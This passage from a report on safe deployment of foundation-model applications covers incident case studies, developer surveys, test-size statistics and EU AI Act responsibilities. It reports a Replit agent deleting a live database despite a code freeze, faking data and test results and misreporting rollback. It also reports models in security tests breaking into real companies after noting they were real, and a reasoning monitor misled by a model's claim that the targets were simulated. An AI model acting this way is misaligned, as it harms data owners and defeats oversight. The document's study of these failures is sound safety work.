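Atlassian has fixed the flaw, which Varonis made public in August 2026. Customers can't remove Rovo completely, so Varonis advised them to disconnect services they don't use, keep Rovo from accessing legal, HR and finance files, and turn off browsing for teams that don't need it. These restrictions make Rovo somewhat less convenient, but they also limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet, which Atlassian's fix doesn't do.

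### Damage without an attacker

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, spent 12 days building software with Replit's coding agent, which could change his live database. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit*, Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, but it reportedly deleted the database anyway. It also produced fake data and test results. The AI Incident Database lists Replit as both developer and deployer, but those labels don't show whose model the agent used.

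The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, so the lasting harm was probably lost time and trust. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered him a refund.

The model failed by disobeying a plain instruction. But an instruction is only text in the input, and Replit had given the agent enough access to break it. To address this access, Masad announced automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change the code. He wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". That is the right standard for a bank to apply to its own tools, because a model that follows the rule 99.9% of the time would still delete a database eventually.

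A chatbot can cause trouble without tools. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023 on Microsoft's Azure AI service to answer questions from business owners. According to Vice, when reporters from The Markup and The City tested it, it advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers and told employers that they could take some of their workers' tips, both of which would have been illegal.

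The cause is unclear because a missing document, a bad search or a misreading by the model would each have produced the same wrong answer. The tests also do not show how many owners followed the advice. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the much larger MyCity project was poorly managed, which may help explain why nobody corrected the bot in time.

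Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, cited a lawsuit against Air Canada over a chatbot's wrong answer and said, "That can't happen to government." But The Markup (2024) reported in April that the city's chatbot was still online after reporters had published its errors.

The city took almost two more years to decide to end the bot. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and cited it as an example of waste, putting its cost at about $500,000. The Markup (2026) reported the decision and that the administration had not yet set a date for taking the bot down.

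Refusal tests would probably have missed these errors, because a landlord who asks about vouchers is making an ordinary request. In the closest experiment, Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested models on harmless questions and found that distracting material made the models much less accurate.

### Grok and its old instructions

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler on the social network X. xAI trained the model and ran the bot itself, without a downstream developer. xAI had connected Grok to users' posts, which the bot read and answered in public.

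xAI blamed an update to the software around the model. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and added old instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. It ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI then removed the old code, reorganised the system and began publishing the new system prompt.

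xAI said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that Wccftech reproduces. If so, the episode comes close to a matched comparison, with the same weights before and after a change of instructions. But xAI had changed other instructions only days earlier. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend it told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The Decoder reports that xAI withdrew such permissions from Grok 3 after the posts. Since xAI reversed both changes, the improvement afterwards can't show which one mattered.

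The word "independent" is also too strong. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and compliance depends partly on training. A different model might have handled xAI's old instructions better, since some models in Weidener and colleagues' experiment were much less sensitive to their prompts than others.

Unlike the three data leaks, this failure certainly reached the public, though its harm is hard to measure. A bank could make the same mistake if a software update restored last year's system prompt. To find the error, the bank would need a record of the exact text the model received, because the version in its files might look correct.

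### Security tests that reached real companies

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during security tests. All three had used Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests. Irregular's test environments resembled applications because one company had connected another company's model to tools and a network, though they were not products with customers.

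In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of data. Irregular gave the model the target's name and its addresses inside the simulation. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company believed one name was fictional, but it matched a real domain. The test machines also had internet access, although Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it had none. Anthropic attributes the contradiction to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

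Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in three incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search missed. The table also includes Google's account of what Gemini did in May.

| Model | What it did | What happened when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside organisations' systems | It had already tried and failed to abort the task |
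| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked the company with the matching name, downloaded user data and deleted records | It wrote that the company was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran | It reasoned that it was in a simulation, and carried on |
| Unreleased Anthropic model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped |
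| Gemini | Guessed passwords and entered three companies' systems | It stopped, according to Google |

Meta said that an error by Irregular let a model onto the internet, where it hacked another company (Reuters, 2026). Meta told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the company's website had the same name as the test's fictional target. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the company's internal systems.

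At least some of these cases caused real harm. Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 used credentials from one of the 15 systems to get into a security company's infrastructure. Google's models reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

Irregular argues that the incident is weak evidence about any particular model, because the real site was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken in. That is a fair point about the models' abilities, but it doesn't settle whether a model should have broken in. Irregular also reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, so the open connection made the break-ins possible but not inevitable.

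Anthropic has changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's training, because Claude had repeatedly described its targets as simulated. In a later assessment, it said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude had written. It now says that the models' reasoning was biased towards evidence that the targets were simulated, and that the models pursued the task recklessly.

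To test this, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original runs and edited the evidence in front of them:

- Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking when the evidence became clearer, and stood down only when it was unambiguous.
- Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
- The unreleased model, which had stopped in the original run, usually carried on when Anthropic ran the same situation again.

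The third result is also reason for caution about Google's account. Gemini stopped in three runs, which is encouraging but does not establish that it would usually stop.

In a separate simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before acting, all three models wrote that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

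An incident at the UK AI Security Institute also suggests that the configuration error was only part of the cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers there had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions.

Anthropic ran its safety-trained models without the safeguards it adds to released products. It estimates that its cyber classifiers, one set of those safeguards, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that auto mode would have blocked two of them. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's argument that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion. A developer that uses one model to supervise another should give the supervisor some evidence not written by the first model.

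Anthropic thinks hacking by an assistant is unlikely in ordinary use, and a bank would not ask for it. A developer could more easily repeat the configuration error, by telling an agent that it is working on test records when a wrong setting has connected it to live ones. Replit's separation of databases guards against this error regardless of the prompt.

### How the causes compare with the experiments

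| Case | Main cause | Who could fix it | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Filters missed instructions in an email | Microsoft | None known |
| ServiceNow | Default settings let agents recruit one another | Customers, through their settings | None reported; a demonstration |
| Rovo | A link could supply the user's request | Atlassian; customers could also limit access | None reported; a demonstration |
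| Replit | The agent ignored an instruction and could delete live data | Replit | Temporary loss of a database |
| MyCity | Wrong answers, for unclear reasons | The city and its contractors | Wrong legal advice; public money |
| Grok | Old instructions returned, perhaps with other causes | xAI | Antisemitic posts in public |
| Security tests | Open internet access, a real company's name and the models' choices | Irregular and the model providers | Break-ins; data taken and deleted in one case |

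The EchoLeak and Rovo cases most closely resemble the attack tests. In both, the assistant combined the three properties that Willison warns about: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data out. The Grok case resembles the system prompt experiments, though those mostly measured refusals and bias rather than abusive public posts.

The Replit incident partly resembles Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, in which some legitimate requests also led to forbidden tool calls. Like most experiments, theirs held permissions fixed. Permissions determined how bad the outcome could be at Replit, and they also mattered in the ServiceNow and Rovo cases. Experimenters have good reason to give all models the same access when comparing them, but access is one of the easiest things for a developer to change.

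The experiments also assume that the set-up is what the experimenter thinks it is, and Irregular's tests failed partly because it wasn't. A model can pass every behavioural test in a sealed environment and still do damage if someone leaves the network open.

None of the seven cases involves a developer's fine-tuning, although fine-tuning weakened refusals in many experiments. The absence of such cases is only weak evidence that fine-tuning is harmless in practice. The owner of a stolen file or deleted database may complain, but someone who gets a harmful answer from a weakened model has no reason to report it.

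### Why the reports give no failure rate

The number of public reports depends on more than how often applications fail:

$$\text{reports} = \text{applications} \times \text{failures per application} \times \text{share of failures that someone reports}.$$

The failure rate of deployed applications can't be calculated from public reports, because nobody has counted the applications that ran without trouble and the share of failures that become public is unknown. Twenty reported failures could come from 2,000 applications, a failure rate of 1%, or from two million, a rate of 0.001%. If only one failure in a hundred becomes public, the true rates would be a hundred times higher.

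That share may well be small. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the break-in. Irregular says it notified the affected companies' model providers in late July, but Google confirmed its cases only in September, after a newspaper report. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) traces the staggered disclosures and includes OpenAI among the four labs.

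Incident databases can also count an incident twice or overstate its harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor with AI-generated summaries. The monitor has two entries for the single Meta case. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (OECD, 2026) reports that the model altered another company's systems, but *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (OECD, 2026) reports no damage. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (OECD, 2025) lists "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back.

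The security tests are hard to count. Irregular describes the disclosures as one underlying issue from a single scenario, while Anthropic says its first three incidents came from three different scenarios. Google counts three companies. Different models attacked the same real domain, so some victims may appear in more than one company's total.

Anthropic's transcripts come closest to providing a proper count. Its first review found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But these were runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and investigators had not confirmed that a connection was open. Four of the six came from one scenario, so the rate is a poor guide to other scenarios. A bank that logs every run of its own agent could calculate a more useful figure if it also records what the agent was permitted to do and checks the runs that nobody complained about.

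## What developers know, test and disclose

Public reports give no failure rate for deployed applications, so developers who want one have to measure it themselves. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked people who build software on other people's models about their safety concerns and how they address them. They interviewed 18 developers for about an hour each, then surveyed 86 through Prolific, a site that recruits research participants.

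The interviewees are not a typical group. The researchers wrote to 667 users of Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and 13 took part. The researchers found the other five interviewees through their own contacts. Ten of the 18 had PhDs. For the survey, the researchers recruited 128 IT workers and dropped 42 who lacked experience or whose account of a recent project was unconvincing. Some participants worked with images or speech rather than text.

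### What developers say they do

Nearly everyone surveyed considered safety important. The table compares their ratings of each concern with 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which the researchers sorted by the same concerns. An incident can count under more than one concern.

| Concern | Rated very or extremely important | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or private content in fine-tuning data | 97% | 7.6% |
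| Unreliable model | 87% | 50.3% |
| Malicious use | 87% | 27.7% |
| Private data leaking from the model | 87% | 2% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 81% | 30.9% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 78% | 32.4% |

The mismatch is weaker evidence of misplaced priorities than it looks. The database relies on publicly visible problems, and users rarely see problems in training data. It also covers self-driving cars and other systems the interviewees didn't work on. Respondents can rate a concern highly without acting on it, so what developers do is more informative than the ratings.

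Fourteen of the 18 interviewees tested their models for safety. Far fewer described making any checks when they chose a model. Five looked up published information about its ethics or robustness, three looked at the data behind it, and three considered who would use the software and what might be sensitive for them. Eight trusted the companies that supplied their models and tools to have followed good practice.

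Gao and colleagues conclude that developers do too little at the selection stage. That conclusion is based only on the interviews, because the survey asked about only those practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. Some interviewees may also have made checks they did not think to describe.

Developers also meant very different things by "testing". One picked questions at random and checked whether the answers seemed safe. Another had software score the answers and sent the low-scoring ones to people for review. In the survey, developers tested more often for bad model behaviour than for misuse. The least common practice was collecting users' feedback on safety, which 12.8% never did.

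When asked what made safety work difficult, respondents agreed most strongly that they lacked people and that models and datasets were poorly documented (both scored 4.26 out of 5). About 85% agreed that they lacked suitable tests and measures, and 74% that they lacked money and time. "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough," one interviewee said. Another found that public tests often did not match their field.

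### What companies publish

Companies that sell finished agents publish little about the agents' safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. For 25 of them, the researchers found no results from the company's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about outside testing. Only four had a system card about the agent itself rather than the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also train the models.

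Almost all of the agents depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so evaluators at least have fewer models to study. The main exceptions came from Chinese developers with their own models. Nine of the agents let the customer choose among models from different providers. A safety result for one of these agents means little unless evaluators report which model it used.

The 25 companies may have tested their products without disclosing it. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents, writing "None found" where they found nothing and "None" only where they confirmed that nothing existed. They gave the 30 companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments. HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, had hired a firm to test the security of its Breeze product by trying to break into it. The researchers found no published methods or results,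 so customers cannot use the test to judge the product.

Unless a buyer asks, it can't tell whether a vendor ran no tests or just didn't publish them. The bank could ask a vendor which version it tested, with which tools and permissions, how many times, and how it decided that an answer or action was unsafe. A vendor that has run tests should be able to answer, even if only in confidence. The index leaves out specialist agents and agents that companies build for internal use, so it provides no direct evidence about assistants like the bank's own.

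Model providers are better at giving advice than evidence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 providers on 100 kinds of information. They averaged about 41% overall but 75% on safeguards for downstream use, which include recommended defences against attacks and instructions for responsible use. Seven of the 13 earned full marks in that category.

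Providers scored much lower on disclosing whether those safeguards work. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how effective their safeguards were. Those three and AI21 Labs were the only providers that tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM released enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. A bank can therefore learn from most providers how to add a filter, but not how many harmful requests will get past it.

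These scores also measure disclosure. A provider that tested before release but published the results three months later would earn no point for its risk tests. The average fell from 58 in 2024, but Wan and colleagues had replaced more than half of the indicators and tightened some of the others. They also gathered the information themselves for six providers that sent no report. Some of the fall was real, since several companies stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed.

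### Model cards and the proposed Safety Card

A developer who downloads a model usually relies on its model card, the accompanying document that describes it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% of the models had a card with at least one word from a list of safety terms.

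That figure is probably too high, because the list includes "capabilities", "availability" and any word beginning with "environment", so a card that explains how to set up a Python environment could count. The more reliable finding is that about a quarter of these very popular models had no card containing any of the listed terms. Popularity did not predict how much a card covered. The company behind the model mattered more. Meta's and Google's cards used more of the terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models.

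Chae and colleagues argue that warnings such as "may generate harmful content" are of little use because they do not tell a developer what anyone tested. Their proposed Safety Card would ask for:

- the models that influenced this one, including any that wrote its training data or judged its answers;
- each stage of safety training, and whether people or another model supplied the feedback;
- its behaviour when someone asks for harm directly, in other words, through role play, over several turns or with a jailbreak;
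- the size of the test set, the judge and the date;
- known failures, and anything nobody tested, such as use with tools.

The entry on influences would help a bank that downloads a finance model trained on another model's answers, because one model can pass bad behaviour to another through data that looks harmless. The card would also state that its results apply only to one release, and that anyone who fine-tunes the model must update or replace the card.

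However, the card recommends only a spot check of key scenarios as the minimum after fine-tuning. That is too little to detect a moderate loss of safety, especially as two training runs on the same data can give different results. Model developers would also fill in the card themselves. Chae and colleagues accept that this invites selective reporting and suggest outside audits and checks by the hosting site. Nobody has yet shown that developers would complete such a card or that it would make applications safer.

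### How to test the assembled application

The bank built its assistant by adding a system prompt, documents, tools, fine-tuning and a filter to the supplied model. Testing every combination of these five additions would take $2^5 = 32$ versions. A smaller plan tests seven: the supplied model, the finished application, and the finished application with each addition removed in turn. The bank sends the same requests to all seven, several times each, because answers vary. If unsafe answers become less frequent when it removes the documents, the documents are contributing to the problem in the finished application. This plan can miss a fault that either of two additions would cause alone, since removing one leaves the other in place.

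The requests should include harmful ones, ordinary ones, and harmless ones that sound suspicious, so that an assistant cannot pass by refusing everything. The bank should also plant instructions in payment references and emails.

General lists of harms are not enough for a specialised business. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues at the financial data company Bloomberg listed risks for investment firms and their software suppliers. They ran openly available guardrail filters on examples that testers wrote to provoke those risks. The filters missed most of the risks.

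This is partly because financial rules forbid things that look harmless elsewhere. An answer that reveals confidential news about a merger, or an advertisement that omits a fact investors need, contains no abuse, violence or malware. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that a widely used general benchmark accepts specialised financial advice as long as it comes with a disclaimer. That may suit a general chatbot, but a firm with legal duties to its clients might still breach them.

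Their list covers investment management and capital markets, so the bank would need its own. Its compliance staff might include the risk of giving a customer the wrong deadline for disputing a charge, or of telling a customer that the bank has reported them for suspected money laundering. The second can be a crime in Britain even if the answer is polite and accurate, and a general filter is unlikely to flag it.

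The tests also have to record actions, because a model can refuse in words after it has made a forbidden call. The bank should log every tool call, check it against written rules, and look at what changed in the database and the outbox. It should count blocked calls separately from completed ones, because many blocked calls mean that the permission checks are preventing most of the harm. The bank should run these tests in a copy of the system with invented customers, and confirm that the copy has no route to the live system, since Irregular's tests went wrong when a supposedly closed network was open.

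A result applies to the version that the bank tested. These changes call for new tests:

| Change | What might be different | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | Any behaviour | Everything |
| The bank retrains the model | Refusals, accuracy, tool use | Everything, on the exact version it will release |
| New documents | Answers and refusals on their subjects | Ordinary and harmful requests that retrieve them |
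| A new tool or wider permissions | Tool calls, and the damage a mistake can do | Actions, and attacks through any data the tool reads |
| A new system prompt | The balance between refusing and helping | Harmful and harmless requests together |

The provider controls the first of these five changes, and the bank controls the other four. Wan and colleagues found that six of the 13 providers, including Amazon and Meta, had not published a protocol for versioning and withdrawing models. The bank should record the model's version with every result and run a short set of tests daily to catch unannounced changes.

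### How many tests are enough

Suppose the assistant fails on a share $p$ of requests. The chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The last column of the table applies each limit to an assistant that handles 10,000 requests a day.

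| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the bank needs about 30,000 tests with no failures. If it spot-checks 20 requests after fine-tuning and finds no failures, the true rate could still be about 14%.

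The assistant also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half of what the bank will accept, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tests without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. To allow one failure under the same limit, the bank needs about 47,000 tests, and it has to choose that plan before it sees the results. If the bank fixes each failure and repeats the same requests until all of them pass, the formula no longer applies, because the bank has fitted the assistant to the test.

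Independence is hard to achieve. A developer can easily produce 30,000 requests by having a model reword 300 of them 100 times each, but versions of one request tend to succeed or fail together. In survey statistics, groups of $m$ similar items are worth about

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. With $m = 100$ and a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 tests are worth about 2,750, and the upper limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. The correlation can be far higher. In Anthropic's computer-use tests, every successful attack on Claude Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios.

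The judge also makes errors. If it catches only half of the failures, finding none in $n$ tests gives an upper limit of $6/n$ on the failure rate, so the bank needs 60,000 tests. If it wrongly flags 1% of good answers, someone has to read 300 false alarms for every 30,000 good answers. However many tests the bank runs, the results apply only to requests like those tested.

### What a small firm can do, and what providers could share

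Checking 30,000 results at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or about six months for one full-time employee. Many small firms could not afford this once, let alone after every update. Smaller tests can still reveal large changes. At the rates that An and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B, a firm that sent 300 harmful requests would expect about one unsafe answer without documents and 28 with them. A test of that size would miss a rise in the rate of unsafe answers from 0.3% to 0.6%.

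A small firm does better to limit the damage from rare, serious failures than to try to prove that they almost never happen. If ordinary software restricts where the assistant can send email, for example, the firm can check that rule like any other code, without running thousands of conversations.

Real use can also supply evidence if somebody checks it. Staff who review 200 conversations a day would review 30,000 real customer conversations in 150 days. But a change to the model, documents or permissions restarts the count. A firm that changes its assistant every month would review only about 6,000 conversations per version, which is enough to support a failure-rate limit of 1 in 2,000 if reviewers find no failures.

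Providers could reduce the work of testing by sharing what they already have, and some laws now require them to share part of it. The most useful material would be the test requests, the scoring rules, and the results for each model version, including the number of tests run. Results with typical documents and tools attached would be more relevant to most developers than results for the model alone. If providers announced updates in advance and kept the old version available for a while, developers would have time to compare the two versions.

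Published tests can end up in training data, and a model may then score well because it has memorised the answers. No provider in Wan and colleagues' index disclosed how far its tests overlapped with its training data. Publishing detailed lists of successful attacks would also help attackers. A provider or trade body could avoid both problems by keeping the tests private and running them on firms' applications for a fee. Banks face much the same harms, so they could share the cost of listing them. Gao and colleagues suggest a checklist for each stage of development, along with light, automated certificates in several tiers. Each certificate would need to name the configuration it covers and lapse when that configuration changes.

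Shared results cannot replace the bank's own tests. To use a provider's 30,000 clean tests, the bank would have to know how much its own additions multiply the failure rate. Failures on ordinary requests are too rare to measure that factor directly, so the bank would have to estimate it from harder requests and assume it also holds for ordinary ones.

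## How law and contracts divide responsibility

If a bank's AI assistant harms a customer, the company that trained the model, the bank, or both may be at fault. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes how responsibility for an AI system spreads across many organisations. The bank uses a model it cannot inspect, from a provider that cannot foresee every use of it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that companies tend to keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably to protect commercial secrets, and that some risks arise only when their technologies interact.

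The European Union's AI Act directly addresses this division of responsibility. The Act would apply to the bank if it offered its assistant in the EU, for example through a new branch in Dublin.

### What the model provider must tell the bank

Under the Act, a company that trains a general-purpose AI model, roughly a foundation model, is the provider of that model. A company that builds a system on the model and offers the system under its own name is the provider of the system. The bank is therefore what the Act calls a downstream provider.

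According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, model providers must give companies that integrate their models enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists what this includes: the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, instructions for integration, and information about the training and testing data. Providers must offer the documentation without waiting for a request, though they may protect trade secrets.

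Article 53 requires a second file, containing the model's evaluation results, which goes to the authorities only when they ask for it. A regulator can therefore obtain test results that the bank has no equivalent right to see. The bank could argue that a much lower refusal rate with tools is a "limitation" it needs to know about, but neither the article nor the Commission's list mentions testing refusals with tools.

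Providers of free and open-source models do not have to produce either file, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities to pose this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The bank therefore has the weakest right to information about small open models, which lost many of their refusals in the experiments.

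The exemption does not cover every model described as open. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) exclude models whose licences forbid commercial use or require extra permission from companies with many users. They also note that a downstream provider can complain to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, if a model provider breaks the rules.

### When the bank takes on a provider's duties

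Article 25 concerns high-risk AI systems, which are subject to the Act's heaviest duties. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the high-risk areas include employment, education and access to essential services. For a bank, the obvious example is software that assesses whether a person is creditworthy. An assistant that explains fees would not normally count as high-risk.

According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

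- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

If the bank had bought its assistant ready-made and then used it to rank loan applicants, it would have become the provider of a high-risk system, even if the weights and code stayed the same. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that does the same with a general chat system and job applicants' CVs. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, as part of a series that had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

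The boundary is less clear if staff rank the applicants themselves and use the assistant only to summarise documents. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. He also thinks the rule on changed purposes fits agents badly, because an agent with access to a company's systems might contribute to a high-risk decision even if nobody deployed it for that purpose.

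When the bank takes over as provider, the original provider must help it. Since the 2026 amendments, this help expressly includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Developers surveyed by Gao and colleagues complained that they lacked this kind of documentation.

But the original provider has no duty to help if it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of sale might be enough. The bank would then have all the duties without any right to the original provider's help under that paragraph.

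Another paragraph of Article 25 partly fills this gap by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and components. The agreement must cover the information and access the provider needs. Open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even if they are open. It is hard to see how the bank would get a signed agreement from a developer who posted a model online for anyone to download.

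The rules on modification also compare each system with its own earlier assessment, so they can miss problems that arise when systems interact. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses an AI risk score to set the alarm thresholds of a second system that monitors patients after surgery. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, so the update probably does not count as a substantial modification. The second system may still perform worse, because it now receives scores unlike those its maker tested it with.

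### The one-third test

Fine-tuning raises a further question, which is whether the bank has become the provider of a new model. The Act accepts that fine-tuning can produce a new model but does not say when. The Commission's 2025 guidelines say that a modifier becomes a model provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, they compare the computing used for training:

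$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}.$$

A common estimate of training compute is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens that the model processes in training. Suppose the bank downloads a model with 8 billion parameters that its provider trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP},$$

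so the threshold is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. The bank trains the model on 50,000 chats of 1,000 tokens each, three times over, which makes 150 million tokens:

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (1.5 \times 10^8) = 7.2 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP}.$$

This is 0.001% of the original compute, and the threshold is about 33,000 times higher. To reach it, the bank would need five trillion tokens, which is five billion chats of that length if each is used once.

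If the bank could not find or estimate the original figure, the guidelines would replace it with a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for others. The bank's compute would still be less than 1/4,000 of the lower threshold.

Retrieval and tools involve no training, so they add nothing to $C_{\text{modification}}$, and the bank gets no closer to the threshold by connecting the model to its accounts. The rules for systems might still apply, for example if the bank used those connections to decide who gets a loan.

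The one-third test measures changes in safety poorly. Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with 100 harmful examples, far fewer than the bank's 50,000 chats. The test can also miss large changes in capability. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most of the techniques studied, such as tool use and better prompting, raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Some of these techniques count as zero under the one-third test.

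One argument for the test is that it is meant to decide who must document a new model, and it would make little sense to treat thousands of companies as model developers because they adjusted a chatbot's tone. The Commission expects few companies that modify models to pass the threshold today and says its approach may change. Its guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

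The guidelines say that when a model is fine-tuned through an API, control of the weights may help decide who modified it. The provider might therefore count as the modifier even though the bank chose the data. A company that passes the threshold generally has to document only its own changes. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the company must notify the Commission and take on the full duties for such models.

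### Dates and enforcement

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July, days before the original deadline for many high-risk systems. The AI Act dates in the table below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the guidelines. The table also includes the start date of the EU's new product liability rules.

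| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, including documentation for downstream providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties; transparency rules for systems begin |
| 9 December 2026 | Member states must apply the new Product Liability Directive |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit |
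| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from model providers, evaluate their models, require safety measures and recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement.

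The Act's transparency rules are the part most likely to affect the bank's fee assistant now. They require that people be told they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The bank can easily comply by displaying a notice, but the notice does not make the assistant's answers more accurate.

The high-risk rules also treat older systems more leniently. Under the amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that launched a credit tool in November 2027 could avoid the rules by not changing the design significantly, so it has a reason to put off major changes, even ones that would make the tool safer.

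### When a customer suffers harm

Unlike the AI Act, the EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) gives people a right to compensation for harm from defective products, and they do not have to prove negligence. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026.

Under the directive, a model can be a component of a larger product. If a defective model makes an application defective, an injured person can claim against either maker. The model's maker has a defence if the defect comes from the application's design. A company becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it back on the market. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose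 or type in a way the maker did not foresee and creates or increases a risk.

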